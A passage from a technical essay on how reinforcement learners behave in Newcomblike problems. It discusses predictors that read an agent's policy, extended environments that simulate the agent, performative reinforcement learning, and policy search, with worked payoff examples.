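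The learner does well here because its estimates are out of date. Its estimate for one box comes from rounds in which it was taking one box, and its estimate for both boxes comes largely from rounds in which it was taking both, so it accidentally compares two policies. A learner that starts out taking both boxes has estimates near 5 for both boxes and 0 for one, and it usually keeps taking both. The starting policy can therefore determine which policy the learner ends up following.

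### Predicting the action or the policy

Most descriptions of Newcomb's problem say only that the predictor is usually right. Bell and colleagues point out in a footnote that the usual version is an ordinary Markov problem. In that version, the predictor forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, so the reward depends only on the action. With an accuracy of c, taking one box gives an average reward of 10c, and taking both gives 5c + 15(1 − c) = 15 − 10c. One box is better whenever c is above 0.75, and a Q-learner that keeps exploring will learn to take it.

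*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) formalizes Newcomb's problem by giving the closed box an even chance of being full and correlating the action with the contents, so that an agent that takes one box finds the million with probability 1 − ε. When ε is small, a learner that averaged its rewards for each choice would come to prefer taking one box.

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested learners on a problem of this type. An underwater robot must decide whether to repair an oil leak while a partner faces the same choice at a second leak. The partner's decision matches the robot's with a fixed probability. The payoffs are:

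| | The partner's decision matches | The partner's decision differs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Don't repair | −3,000 | −1,000 |

Adding 4,000 to each payoff and dividing by 200 gives 10, 0, 5 and 15, the payoffs in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. Repairing the leak corresponds to taking one box. The only difference is that the match depends on the robot's action instead of its policy.

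Meyer and colleagues ran two ε-greedy learners for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 50 runs. One used SARSA with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and the other used average payoffs. Both learned to repair when the probability of a match was high and not to repair when it was low. When the probability was near 0.75, the SARSA learner chose at random. The two actions are worth the same at 0.75, so there is no better action to learn, though Meyer and colleagues attribute the random choices to an inconsistent environment.

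The same kind of algorithm can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same payoffs. For an ε-greedy learner that usually takes one box and takes both in 5% of rounds, the two kinds of predictor fill the closed box equally often:

| The predictor foresees | Closed box full | Average payoff of one box | Average payoff of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 95% of rounds | 10 | 5 |
| The action probabilities | 95% of rounds | 9.5 | 14.5 |

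The large difference is in the rounds when the learner explores, which supply all its evidence about taking both boxes. A predictor that uses only the learner's action probabilities does not respond to an individual exploratory choice, so the learner cannot find out by exploring how the predictor would respond to a change of policy.

Many predictors could fall between the two. Suppose the predictor foresees the actual choice with probability m and otherwise relies on p. Taking one box is then worth 10m + 10(1 − m)p, and taking both is worth 5 + 10(1 − m)p. The difference is 10m − 5, so a learner will come to prefer one box if the predictor foresees its actual choice more than half the time.

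Oesterheld and colleagues note that a predictor could not foresee a computer program's randomized choice from its source code alone. It would also need the exact state of the machine, including its random number generator, and any unpredictable input, such as video or a hardware source of randomness. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can randomize while a predictor can still work out the probabilities from its code.

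The distinction also appears in the philosophical debate. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, discusses Wolpert and Benford's claim that Newcomb's problem is incompletely specified. On one reading, the prediction is very likely to be correct whichever choice the person makes; on the other, it is statistically independent of the choice. Neal rejects the second reading because it removes the predictor's skill, which is the point of the problem.

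For a fixed p, the prediction made by Bell and colleagues' predictor is independent of the action, so a learner that looked for a correlation between the two would find none. The predictor is still right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% at p = 0.9 and 100% for an agent that never randomizes. Comparing different policies reveals its skill.

Neal's own conclusion also depends on how the predictor works. Neal argues that a person should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns among people. Near-perfect prediction, however, would require simulating the person's thoughts, so the person could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. They should then take one box, because their choice might determine the prediction. Neal considers such simulations of people beyond present technology, but a predictor can simulate a computer program by running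 a copy of it.

### Environments that simulate the agent

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues built "extended environments", which use a copy of the agent to predict its actions. These environments can base rewards on what the copy does in situations the agent is not in.

In one of them, Tempting Button, the agent sees a button in a random 25% of rounds. If it pushes the button it gets 1, and if it doesn't it gets −1. In the other rounds its action has no effect. The environment asks the copy what it would do if there were a button, and the agent gets −1 if the copy would push and 1 if it wouldn't. If the agent pushes buttons with probability q, its average reward is

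0.25 · (2q − 1) + 0.75 · (1 − 2q) = 0.5 − q

An agent that never pushes earns 0.5 per round, and one that always pushes earns −0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps each and repeated the test with five random seeds. The last column gives the rate of pushing that would produce each score, if the agent and its copy push equally often:

| Algorithm | Average reward per round | Corresponding rate of pushing |
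|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to push each button, which would average 0. The theory predicts this for Q-learning. When a button is present, pushing it gives 2 more reward than leaving it alone, whatever the policy. In the other rounds, all actions give the same reward. Always pushing is therefore the only ratifiable way to respond to buttons. The theorem doesn't cover A2C and PPO, which are policy gradient methods, but their advantage estimates are based on the same comparison.

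Other extended environments depend on more than the current policy. In Ignore Rewards, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been 0, and −1 otherwise. To check this, the environment trains a copy of the agent on the same history with every reward set to 0. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2022) explains that a Newcomblike decision process can query the agent's present policy, while an extended environment can also query what the agent would do after different training.

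Alexander and colleagues propose a modification called the reality check. The modified agent checks its history for any action it would not have taken. If it finds one, it treats the history as unreal and repeats its first action from then on. Its real behavior doesn't change, because its real history contains only its own choices. But in Ignore Rewards, the copy with no rewards soon finds an action it would not have taken and starts repeating its first action. The environment then rewards the agent for repeating its first action, which an ordinary learner can discover.

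They tested the reality check on two tasks that build on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. One combined CartPole with Ignore Rewards, and the other combined it with an environment that rewards the agent for acting as though its learning rate were half as large. They ran DQN and PPO ten times on each task, for 10,000 CartPole episodes each time, and the reality check significantly improved both algorithms on both tasks.

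The improvement comes from a rule the designers added, not from anything the agents learned about themselves. The rule also works only when the environment gives the copy a history that could not have occurred. In Tempting Button, the environment changes only the latest observation, so the copy's past actions are all genuine and the reality check makes no difference.

Alexander and Pedersen suggest giving the agent the missing information. They want characters in a computer game to ignore a player they can see, so the training environment penalizes a character for acting differently than it would if the player were invisible. They modify the agent so that each observation includes the action it would take if the player were invisible. The character can then avoid the penalty by taking that action, and an ordinary learner should be able to learn this. They argue for the method but do not test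 it.

The same addition would not be enough in Tempting Button. If a Q-learner were told, in each round without a button, whether it would have pushed one, it could predict its reward perfectly. But no action in that round would change the reward, and leaving a button alone in an earlier round would earn −1 without directly changing what the copy does later. The later rewards depend on the agent's policy for buttons, and a table of action values has no entry for a policy. An agent can instead assign values to whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a version of Newcomb's problem, with an agent that knows the payoffs in advance.

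## Searching over policies instead of valuing single actions

A learner that scores whole policies can avoid being misled by action values in Newcomb's problem. It follows one policy until the predictor has responded to it, records the average reward, does the same with a second policy, and keeps the better of the two. In Bell and colleagues' version of the problem, a policy that takes one box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average. A learner that tries p = 0.2 and then p = 0.8 sees averages of 6 and 9, so it moves towards taking one box. With the same predictor and payoffs, a Q-learner whose estimates keep up with its policy moves towards taking both boxes.

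### The missing term

The probability p affects the payoff in two ways. It determines how often the agent takes one box, and it determines what the predictor expects. If the predictor expects one box with probability f, the average payoff is 5 − 5p + 10f:

| | Predictor expects f = 0 | Predictor expects f = 0.5 | Predictor expects f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays p = 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Agent plays p = 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
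| Agent plays p = 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Comparing action values means comparing entries within a column, where the top entry is always the highest. But a predictor that reads the policy keeps f equal to p, so the agent can earn only the amounts on the diagonal, which are 5, 7.5 and 10.

Calculus separates the two effects. Let Q₁ = 10p be the value of taking one box and Q₂ = 5 + 10p the value of taking both. The policy earns J(p) = p·Q₁ + (1 − p)·Q₂, and the product rule gives

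J′(p) = [Q₁ − Q₂] + [p·Q₁′ + (1 − p)·Q₂′] = −5 + 10 = +5

The first bracket is the effect of changing the agent's behaviour while the environment stays fixed, and the second is the environment's response. Ordinary policy gradient methods estimate only the first, so they get −5 even though they adjust the policy directly.

The result depends on whether the reward data include the predictor's response, not on the algorithm's name. Suppose a learner chooses between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 at the start of each week, and the predictor reads that choice before the first round. The weekly average reward is 7 for p = 0.4 and 8 for p = 0.6. Q-learning and the ordinary policy gradient would both learn to prefer 0.6, since each action is a whole policy. A program that searches over policies in a simulator with a frozen forecast would get −5 again.

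### Stable and optimal policies

Machine learning researchers call this situation performativity, where a prediction or policy changes the thing it was fitted to. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that approves loans by credit score. The bank's approval rate affects people's capital and therefore the scores of later applicants, so the best rule for today's applicants may not be the best rule to adopt.

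*Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the framework for models that make predictions, and *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended it to agents that act over time. The later paper distinguishes performatively stable policies from performatively optimal ones. A policy is stable if, in the environment it creates, no other policy would earn more. A policy is optimal if it earns the most when each policy faces the environment it creates. In the table above, a stable policy has the highest entry in its own column, and an optimal policy has the highest entry on the diagonal. Always taking both boxes is stable and earns 5, while always taking one box is optimal and earns 10.

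Mandal and colleagues prove with an even smaller example that a stable policy can differ from the policy with the highest average reward. An agent takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ and action b gives 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a positive number below 1/4. Action b is better whenever θ is above 0, so the only stable policy is to always take b, which gives a reward of 1/2. But sometimes taking a raises the reward for b. The average reward is 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ², which peaks at 1/2 + ε/8 when θ = 1/4.

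The usual way to look for a stable policy is repeated retraining. The designers deploy a policy, observe the resulting environment, find the best policy for that environment, deploy it, and repeat. In Newcomb's problem, this reaches "always take both boxes" after one round. In Death in Damascus, where the agent does best by avoiding the city that Death expects it to choose, retraining alternates forever between always fleeing and always staying, much as the ε-greedy learner kept switching cities.

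Mandal and colleagues make retraining settle by adding a penalty that discourages extreme policies. In a problem with one state, the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared action probabilities. For Death in Damascus, if the current policy stays with probability d, the best penalized response is to stay with probability

d′ = 1/2 − (10/λ)(d − 1/2)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 20, the distance from 1/2 halves each time, and a policy that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.3, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.525. With λ = 5, the distance doubles until the agent alternates between always staying and always fleeing.

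The general theorem has the same form. If the rewards and transitions change at a bounded rate as the policy changes, retraining converges for a large enough λ. The λ that guarantees this grows with the environment's sensitivity and with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 for γ = 0.9.

Another test of retraining used a grid where a learner steers a piece towards a goal and other agents can vote to override its moves. Retraining did not converge when those agents reacted too abruptly to the learner's policy. When they reacted less abruptly, it converged only if the penalty was strong enough.

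A strong penalty also changes where retraining ends. In Newcomb's problem with λ = 20, retraining settles at p = 0.375, where taking both boxes would still earn 1.875 more than the policy does. That policy earns 6.875, more than the stable policy, but only because the penalty pulls every policy towards an even mixture.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining also comes close to the optimal policy when the environment barely responds. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the environment's response is twice as large as the direct effect of the action.

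*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that policy gradients have the same limitation. In its setting, the joint policy of several agents changes the environment. When each agent followed an ordinary policy gradient, the best joint policy reached during learning was approximately stable, with an error that depended on how strongly the environment responded to the agents' joint policy.

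### When stable and ratifiable policies coincide

Stability resembles ratifiability, which requires a policy to take only actions that are best given that policy. In a problem with one state, the two conditions are identical. Once the environment is fixed, a policy's payoff is an average of the values of its actions, so a policy has the highest possible payoff in that environment if and only if it takes only the best actions.

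With several states, it matters which states the policy visits. Suppose an agent can take $1 and stop, or move on to a second table and choose between $0 and $10. Its policy is to take the $1, but it would take the $0 if it reached the second table. Under this policy, moving on is worth $0, so taking the $1 is the best action in the only state the agent visits. The policy is ratifiable in that state, but it is not stable, because another policy in the same environment could move on and take the $10.

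A policy that is ratifiable in every state is stable, but a stable policy only has to be ratifiable in the states it visits and can do anything in the others. A learner that keeps exploring all states would discover the $10, so for such learners the two conditions are equivalent.

Mandal and colleagues seem mistaken when they write that Bell and colleagues' random environments do not lead "to a notion of equilibrium". Individual rewards are random, but their averages are fixed functions of the policy, and a ratifiable policy is an equilibrium in those averages.

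### Measuring the slope by deploying policies

To find an optimal policy, a learner needs the whole slope, including the response. The most direct way to measure it is to deploy two slightly different policies and compare their total rewards. In Newcomb's problem, p = 0.6 earns 8 and p = 0.4 earns 7, so the estimated slope is (8 − 7)/0.2 = 5, which is correct. The learner does not need to know that a predictor exists. This is called a zeroth-order method because it uses only the function's values, not its derivatives.

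Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to problems with many states. A policy then has S(A − 1) free probabilities, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u in which to change the policy, such that the probabilities in each state still add up to 1.
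2. Evaluate the policies π + δu and π − δu, each in the environment that it brings about.
3. Multiply the difference in value by u and by S(A − 1)/(2δ). Average the results over N random directions to estimate the gradient.
4. In each state, find the action with the largest entry in the estimated gradient. Construct a policy that gives this action nearly all the probability.
5. Move the current policy a small fraction of the way towards the constructed one.

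Steps 4 and 5 are a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method for optimizing within a bounded region. This version keeps every action's probability above a small minimum, so that π + δu and π − δu are both valid policies.

The objective also includes a bonus, weighted by λ, for the entropy (randomness) of the policy. In Newcomb's problem with λ = 5, the best policy under this objective takes one box 73% of the time. Retraining with the same bonus would settle on a policy that takes one box 27% of the time. The best policy earns about 8.7, and the retrained policy earns about 6.3.

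Chen and Huang assume that rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the policy and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability. Under these conditions, the algorithm finds a nearly stationary policy, one where no small change would raise the objective much. If the entropy bonus is also strong compared with the environment's response, every stationary policy is optimal for the objective, so the algorithm finds the best one. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations.

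The experiment has five states and four actions, with γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.5. The reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy takes it, so the environment rewards predictability. The transitions also depend on the policy. Both methods start from the uniform policy, which takes each action a quarter of the time.

Retraining never leaves the uniform policy it starts from. Under that policy, every action gives a reward of 0.25 and leads to the same distribution of next states, so no action looks better than another, and the entropy bonus favours staying uniform. Not counting the bonus, the uniform policy yields 0.25 per step, or 5 in total after discounting, while a policy that always takes the same action yields 1 per step, or 20 in total. Chen and Huang's algorithm leaves the uniform policy and reaches higher values. It ran for 401 iterations with 1,000 directions each,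 a total of 802,000 policy evaluations.

The theorem does not explain this success, because its condition, which would make every stationary policy optimal, fails here. The four actions are interchangeable, so by symmetry the slope at the uniform policy is exactly zero, and the uniform policy is stationary. It is not optimal, because even with the entropy bonus it scores about 18.9, while always taking the same action scores 20. The algorithm probably moved away from the uniform policy because tiny numerical errors made one action's estimate the largest, and the size of a Frank-Wolfe step does not depend on how large that estimate is. The experiment still shows that retraining can get stuck at a poor policy when a search over policies does not.

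### Calculating the response from a model

If the agent has a model of how the environment responds, it can calculate the missing term instead of measuring it. Basu and colleagues derive the formula for this. At each step, the ordinary policy gradient multiplies the estimated advantage Â by ∇log π(a|s), the direction that makes the action more likely. Their version, before discounting, is

Â · [∇log π(a|s) + ∇log P_π(s′|s,a)] + ∇r_π(s,a)

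Here P_π is the probability of the next state and r_π is the reward, both of which depend on the policy. The second term in the brackets favours changes to the policy that make good next states more likely, and the last term favours changes that raise the reward directly. In Newcomb's problem there are no later states, and the reward for either choice rises by 10 for each unit of p, so the last term is the missing +10.

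The estimate Â has to come from the rewards that actually followed, as in Basu and colleagues' algorithm. The exact advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), does not depend on which next state occurred, so the transition term, which would multiply it by ∇log P_π, would be zero on average.

This method needs fewer evaluations than Chen and Huang's, but the agent must know how the reward and transition probabilities would change with its own parameters. For Newcomb's problem, writing down these derivatives would require knowing how the predictor works.

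Basu and colleagues say their algorithm converges to optimal policies, but their theorems leave an error that further training does not remove. In the special case they analyse most closely, this error is about R/(1 − γ), where rewards lie between −R and R. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 and the guarantee allows a shortfall of 10, so a policy that earned nothing would satisfy it.

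The experimental evidence is stronger. In a grid world, over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds, the algorithm reached a value of about 18, a version with an entropy bonus reached about 11, and repeated retraining stayed near 0. The policy from repeated retraining hardly changed between iterations, so it was the best of the three on stability. Basu and colleagues note that this grid world is the only benchmark available for such algorithms.

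### Mixtures of policies

If the environment responds abruptly, there may be no stable policy. This happens in the version of Death in Damascus where Death always goes to the city the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus in a tie. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent draw a policy at random before each episode, and the environment then responds to the policy drawn. This mixture of policies is stable if no fixed policy would earn more on average across the environments that the drawn policies produce.

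Suppose the agent stays in Damascus with probability 0.5 in half of its episodes and with probability 0.499 in the other half. Death goes to Damascus in the first half and to Aleppo in the second, so the agent earns 5 and 4.99, for an average of 4.995. Any fixed policy would earn an average of 5 against this pattern of moves by Death, so the mixture is 0.005 short of being stable. Moving the two probabilities closer together would reduce the gap further.

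Mandal distinguishes two measures of the gap. The global gap is the most that any fixed rival policy would gain. The local gap compares the rival's actions with those of the deployed policies only in the states the deployed policies visit, weighted by how often they visit them. For a single policy, a local gap of zero means the policy is ratifiable in the states it visits.

A simple algorithm reduces the local gap in any environment, however abruptly it responds. After each deployment, the agent multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η · w(s) · Q(s,a)) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here w(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spent in the state, and η is a step size. After T deployments, an equal mixture of all the policies used has a local gap of at most

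1/(1 − γ)² · √(S ln A / 2T)

With five states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 takes about 3.5 million deployments.

No algorithm can do the same for the global gap. Mandal proves this with a chain of stages, each with a safe action and a risky one. The agent gets a reward only if it survives every stage. The chain has two versions, which differ in which action is safe, and the environment always picks the version that the deployed policy survives less often.

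In a two-stage chain where the wrong action is always fatal, an agent can choose almost evenly at each stage, tipped slightly one way or the other so that each version occurs half the time. It then survives about a quarter of its episodes. Changing its choice at one stage would not help, because each action is safe in half of the episodes, so the local gap is almost zero. But a rival that took action 1 at both stages would survive whenever the first version occurred, which is half the time. Checking one change at a time misses this improvement because the agent gains only by changing both choices together. Mandal proves that every mixture here has a global gap of at least one sixteenth of the value of certain survival.

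The global gap can be small if the transition probabilities stay close to some fixed reference, however the rewards respond. Mandal's upper bound on the gap then approaches γε/(1 − γ)³ as the number of deployments grows, where ε limits how far the transition probabilities can move from the reference. A second proof shows that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below γε/(8(1 − γ)) when the agent can observe only a limited number of episodes. For γ = 0.9, the upper bound is 800 times the lower one, so the size of the unavoidable gap remains uncertain.

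Even a perfectly stable mixture of policies can earn little. Mandal's definition tests a rival policy in environments that respond to the deployed policies, not in the environment that would result from deploying the rival. In Newcomb's problem, a rival that always takes both boxes therefore appears to beat any mixture that sometimes takes one. The only stable choice is to always take both, which earns 5.

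### Learners that score whole policies

The simplest policy search treats each candidate policy as an arm of a bandit. In Newcomb's problem, the arms could be the values of p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the predictor reads the policy in use, each arm has a fixed average payoff between 5 and 10. The problem is then an ordinary Markov problem again, and Q-learning with enough exploration will find p = 1. Bell and colleagues report that Albert and Heiner (2001) and Oesterheld (2018) studied learners that assign values directly to what the agent chooses. Such learners typically converge to the candidate with the highest average reward given that the agent has chosen it.

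This works only if the predictor responds to the policy the learner has drawn. Suppose the learner draws "always take one box" with probability q and "always take both" otherwise, and the predictor knows q but cannot foresee the draw. The two policies then have the same payoffs as the two actions had before, so the learner ends up taking both boxes. Mandal excludes this case by assuming that the environment responds to the drawn policy, not to the probabilities of drawing each one.

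The number of candidates also grows quickly. With 11 possible probabilities in each of ten states, there are about 26 billion policies. Harb and colleagues (2020) proposed policy evaluation networks, which predict a policy's expected reward from a description of it, so that a learner can generalize from the policies it has tried. In Newcomb's problem, a straight line through the results for p = 0.2 and p = 0.5, which are 6 and 7.5, correctly predicts 10 for p = 1. But extrapolation can also fail badly. In Bell and colleagues' example with an average payoff of p − 100(p − 1/2)², a straight line through the results for the same two policies would predict a high payoff for p = 1, which is nearly the worst policy. Bell and colleagues think policy evaluation networks could in principle avoid the failures of action values, but Harb and colleagues did not test them on problems of this kind, and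 it is unclear how practical they are.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that calculates the values of policies instead of learning them. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent can consider a set of possible environments without assigning probabilities to them, and judges each policy by its worst case. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box contains 1 and the closed box contains 10 or nothing. The predictor has accuracy α and expects one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average payoff is therefore

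10 · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

The slope of expected reward in p, the probability of taking one box, is 10(2α − 1) − 1, where α is the predictor's accuracy. The −1 is the reward lost by leaving the open box, and 10(2α − 1) is the effect of the predictor's response. The slope is positive when α is above 0.55, so taking one box is then better. At α = 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 on average, and always taking both earns 2.

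The agent evaluates a grid of policies with this kind of calculation and picks the best. Over 1,000 simulated episodes at each level of accuracy, it consistently chose the optimal policy. But the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the environment was fully known. The agent had nothing to learn, and the worst-case rule had no effect. Any planner that let the forecast vary with the policy would have made the same choice.

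The agent does learn in another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, where the environment does not respond to the policy. Two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but in risky worlds the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent's median regret was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a greedy Bayesian agent that assumed that only 1% were. When 1% of worlds were risky, the agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent, whose assumption was correct.

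### What the search costs

A learner that scores policies gets one noisy number from each deployment. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a single payoff at p = 0.4 or p = 0.6 has a standard deviation of about 5.5, while the average payoffs of the two policies differ by only 1. The average payoff rises with p at a slope of 5, and estimating that slope with a standard error of 1 takes 1,500 rounds of each policy. Comparing p = 0.49 with p = 0.51 takes about 156,000 rounds of each to reach the same standard error.

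Comparing policies that are further apart reduces the noise. At p = 0 and p = 1, the payoffs are always 5 and 10, so one round of each is enough to compare them. But comparing distant policies can miss better ones in between. If the payoff is p − 100(p − 1/2)², p = 0 and p = 1 earn −25 and −24, while policies near p = 1/2 earn much more.

The predictor must also be present during training and respond as it will later. In Bell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car goes through a trial in which it chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may look better. Once many such cars are on the road and people know that they avoid risks, drivers may cut in front of them more often. Scoring the two styles as whole policies during the trial would not have revealed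 this, because the other drivers had not yet had a chance to respond.

When the predictor responds late, a learner that compares policies can estimate the slope less accurately than one that ignores the response. Suppose a learner alternates between p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, and the predictor always expects the policy from the previous deployment. When the learner uses 0.6, the predictor expects 0.4, and the payoff is 5 − 3 + 4 = 6. When it uses 0.4, the predictor expects 0.6, and the payoff is 5 − 2 + 6 = 9. The learner credits each policy with the response to the other, so it estimates the slope as (6 − 9)/0.2 = −15. The true slope is +5, and a method that ignored the response would get −5.

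The remedy is to keep each policy in place until the environment has adjusted, and to ignore the rewards received before that point. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) studies environments that depend on their own previous state as well as on the current policy. One of its methods deploys the same policy several times before retraining, although the method aims for a stable policy, not an optimal one. If a predictor's forecast moves halfway towards the current policy with each deployment, it takes seven deployments to close 99% of the distance. If the predictor's rate of adjustment is unknown, the learner also has to find out how long to wait.

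## Whether learned values solve the problem of counterfactuals or hide it

A reinforcement learner can correct its estimate of the ten-dollar bill's value by taking the bill, while an agent that searches for proofs about itself may never value it correctly. But in Newcomb's problem, accurate estimates can lead the learner to the smaller prize. Some researchers think experience solves the problem of counterfactuals for any agent worth building, or at least for any decision that repeats. Others think experience only hides the problem, or doubt that there is a correct answer to learn.

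### The case for relying on experience

A trained agent's designers specify which outputs count as actions, and the agent learns what follows each one by trying it. It does not condition on impossible events or search for proofs about its own code. If rewards depend only on states and actions, enough exploration gives it the correct values. On this view, the five-and-ten problem is a fault in one unusual agent design.

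Predictors are an exception, but Bell and colleagues think that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike. Most of a self-driving car's surroundings, for example, respond to the car's actions, not its policy. Bell and colleagues add that methods based on action values are well developed, whereas researchers would have to build general methods for Newcomblike problems from scratch. Existing methods also sometimes find the best policy despite a predictor. Some learn to choose each move with equal probability in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues therefore suggest extending these methods to detect and correct their own failures.

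A small change to Newcomb's problem shows when a partial response does harm. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's policy in a fraction w of rounds and fills the closed box by coin toss in the others. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the payoffs are:

- taking one box: 10wp + 5(1 − w)
- taking both boxes: 5 more than that
- the policy as a whole: 10wp + 5(1 − w) + 5(1 − p)

The policy's payoff changes with p at a rate of 10w − 5. If w is below 1/2, always taking both boxes is the best policy, and a learner that compares action values finds it. The learner goes wrong only when w is above 1/2, because the environment's response then outweighs the direct effect of the action. At w = 0.6, the learner earns 7 when it could earn 8, and at w = 1 it earns 5 when it could earn 10.

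This supports relying on experience in many cases, but it doesn't follow from most of the environment being unresponsive. Roads and traffic lights respond only to a car's actions, but they may affect a careful car and an assertive one equally, so the difference between the two driving styles could still depend mainly on other drivers.

### Decisions that repeat and decisions that occur once

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, approaches decision puzzles through learning theory. An agent must have learned that the boxes and the predictor exist, so a puzzle that leaves out that experience may be badly posed. Kosoy would instead ask what an algorithm can guarantee over a sequence of tasks. The usual guarantee is a regret bound, which limits how much less reward the agent gets than one that already knew the environment.

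This approach can cover some decisions that look unique. To study agents that can read each other's code, Kosoy would pair up learners from a population for one game at a time and show each the other's program. A learner might never meet the same opponent twice, but it could learn how certain kinds of programs tend to behave.

A regret bound alone gives little information about a single decision. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an algorithm's total regret after T rounds is at most √T. After 10,000 rounds, its average regret is at most 0.01 per round. After one round, the bound is 1, which every choice satisfies.

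The agent could prepare by thinking, just as someone who has just learned the rules of chess can play through many games in their head before their first real move. Kosoy has proposed a learner that can run programs on a computer to learn how they behave before it needs the results. Such an agent could practise for a decision it will face only once. But if the decision involves a predictor, the agent has to practise with a predictor that responds as the real one will.

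Irreversible decisions are harder. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, one of which destroys it, and nothing indicates which. An agent that knew the environment would always survive. No learner can survive the first press more than half the time in both possible worlds, so no learner can have low regret in both. Kosoy generally answers such impossibility results by saying that they apply to every agent, so failing to meet an impossible standard is not a defect of learning. That is right, but the agent still needs information about the buttons from another source, such as a human or a safe test.

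Repetition can also change the problem. Neal requires that participants in Newcomb's problem have no reason to influence later predictions, which probably means that nobody can take part twice. If the predictor instead expects the agent to repeat its last choice, taking one box reduces the agent's reward by 5 now but puts 10 in the closed box next time, which is worth 10γ after discounting. If γ is above 0.5, a Q-learner that remembers its last choice and keeps exploring will learn to take one box.

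Even a committed two-boxer would agree with taking one box in the repeated game, because doing so causes a later reward. In the final round there is no later reward, so the same reasoning favours taking both boxes. Learning to take one box in the repeated game therefore doesn't settle what to do in the original game, which is played only once.

### What exploration leaves out

Demski and Garrabrant argue that exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably. Taking the same action routinely can have different effects, as with the security guard whose one-off theft the interviewer cannot foresee. More exploration of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the effect of acting unpredictably.

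Demski and Garrabrant also explain why decision problems look easier from the outside. Someone who writes down the five-and-ten problem describes the situation first, then supplies an agent, and can try another if that one does badly. Before supplying any agent, the writer has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a hole where the agent goes, which they consider most of the work.

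Designers of reinforcement learning systems make the same division when they define the actions, so the learner never has to work out which parts of the world its choice controls. A table of action values has entries for the program's own outputs, while a copy of the program elsewhere counts as part of the environment. This is harmless unless a copy or forecast of the agent affects the outcome, in which case more data will not correct the division.

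Demski and Garrabrant study agents that know their own actions because the failure of these agents shows that nobody fully understands how to work out the consequences of an action, even when everything is known and the agent only has to choose the larger amount of money. Their main worry is not that future machines will get stuck in this way.

An engineer could reply that a system can work without a complete theory behind it. This is a good reply when the engineer can test the system in the environment where it will operate, but a weaker one if the system will later encounter predictors that were absent from the test.

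### Whether there is a fact to learn

The researcher Jessica Taylor has considered a robot that learns its source code is A and then chooses action X, although it believes it could have chosen Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A always outputs X. It is logically impossible for A to output Y given those observations, so it is unclear what it means to say that the robot could have chosen Y.

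According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Before choosing, the agent is uncertain what it will do and can reason about each possible action, but afterwards only one possibility remains. One drawback of this view is that judgements about the alternatives depend on how much the judge can calculate. An observer who already knows which action the agent takes has no basis for saying whether another would have been better. An agent that works out its own action too early is in the same position and can be misled by a spurious proof.

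Taylor came to prefer an alternative called policy-dependent source code. If the robot had chosen Y, it would have had different code, B, and the robot would have seen B when it looked. That world is consistent, but the programmers would have had to write different code, so imagining a different action also requires imagining a different past.

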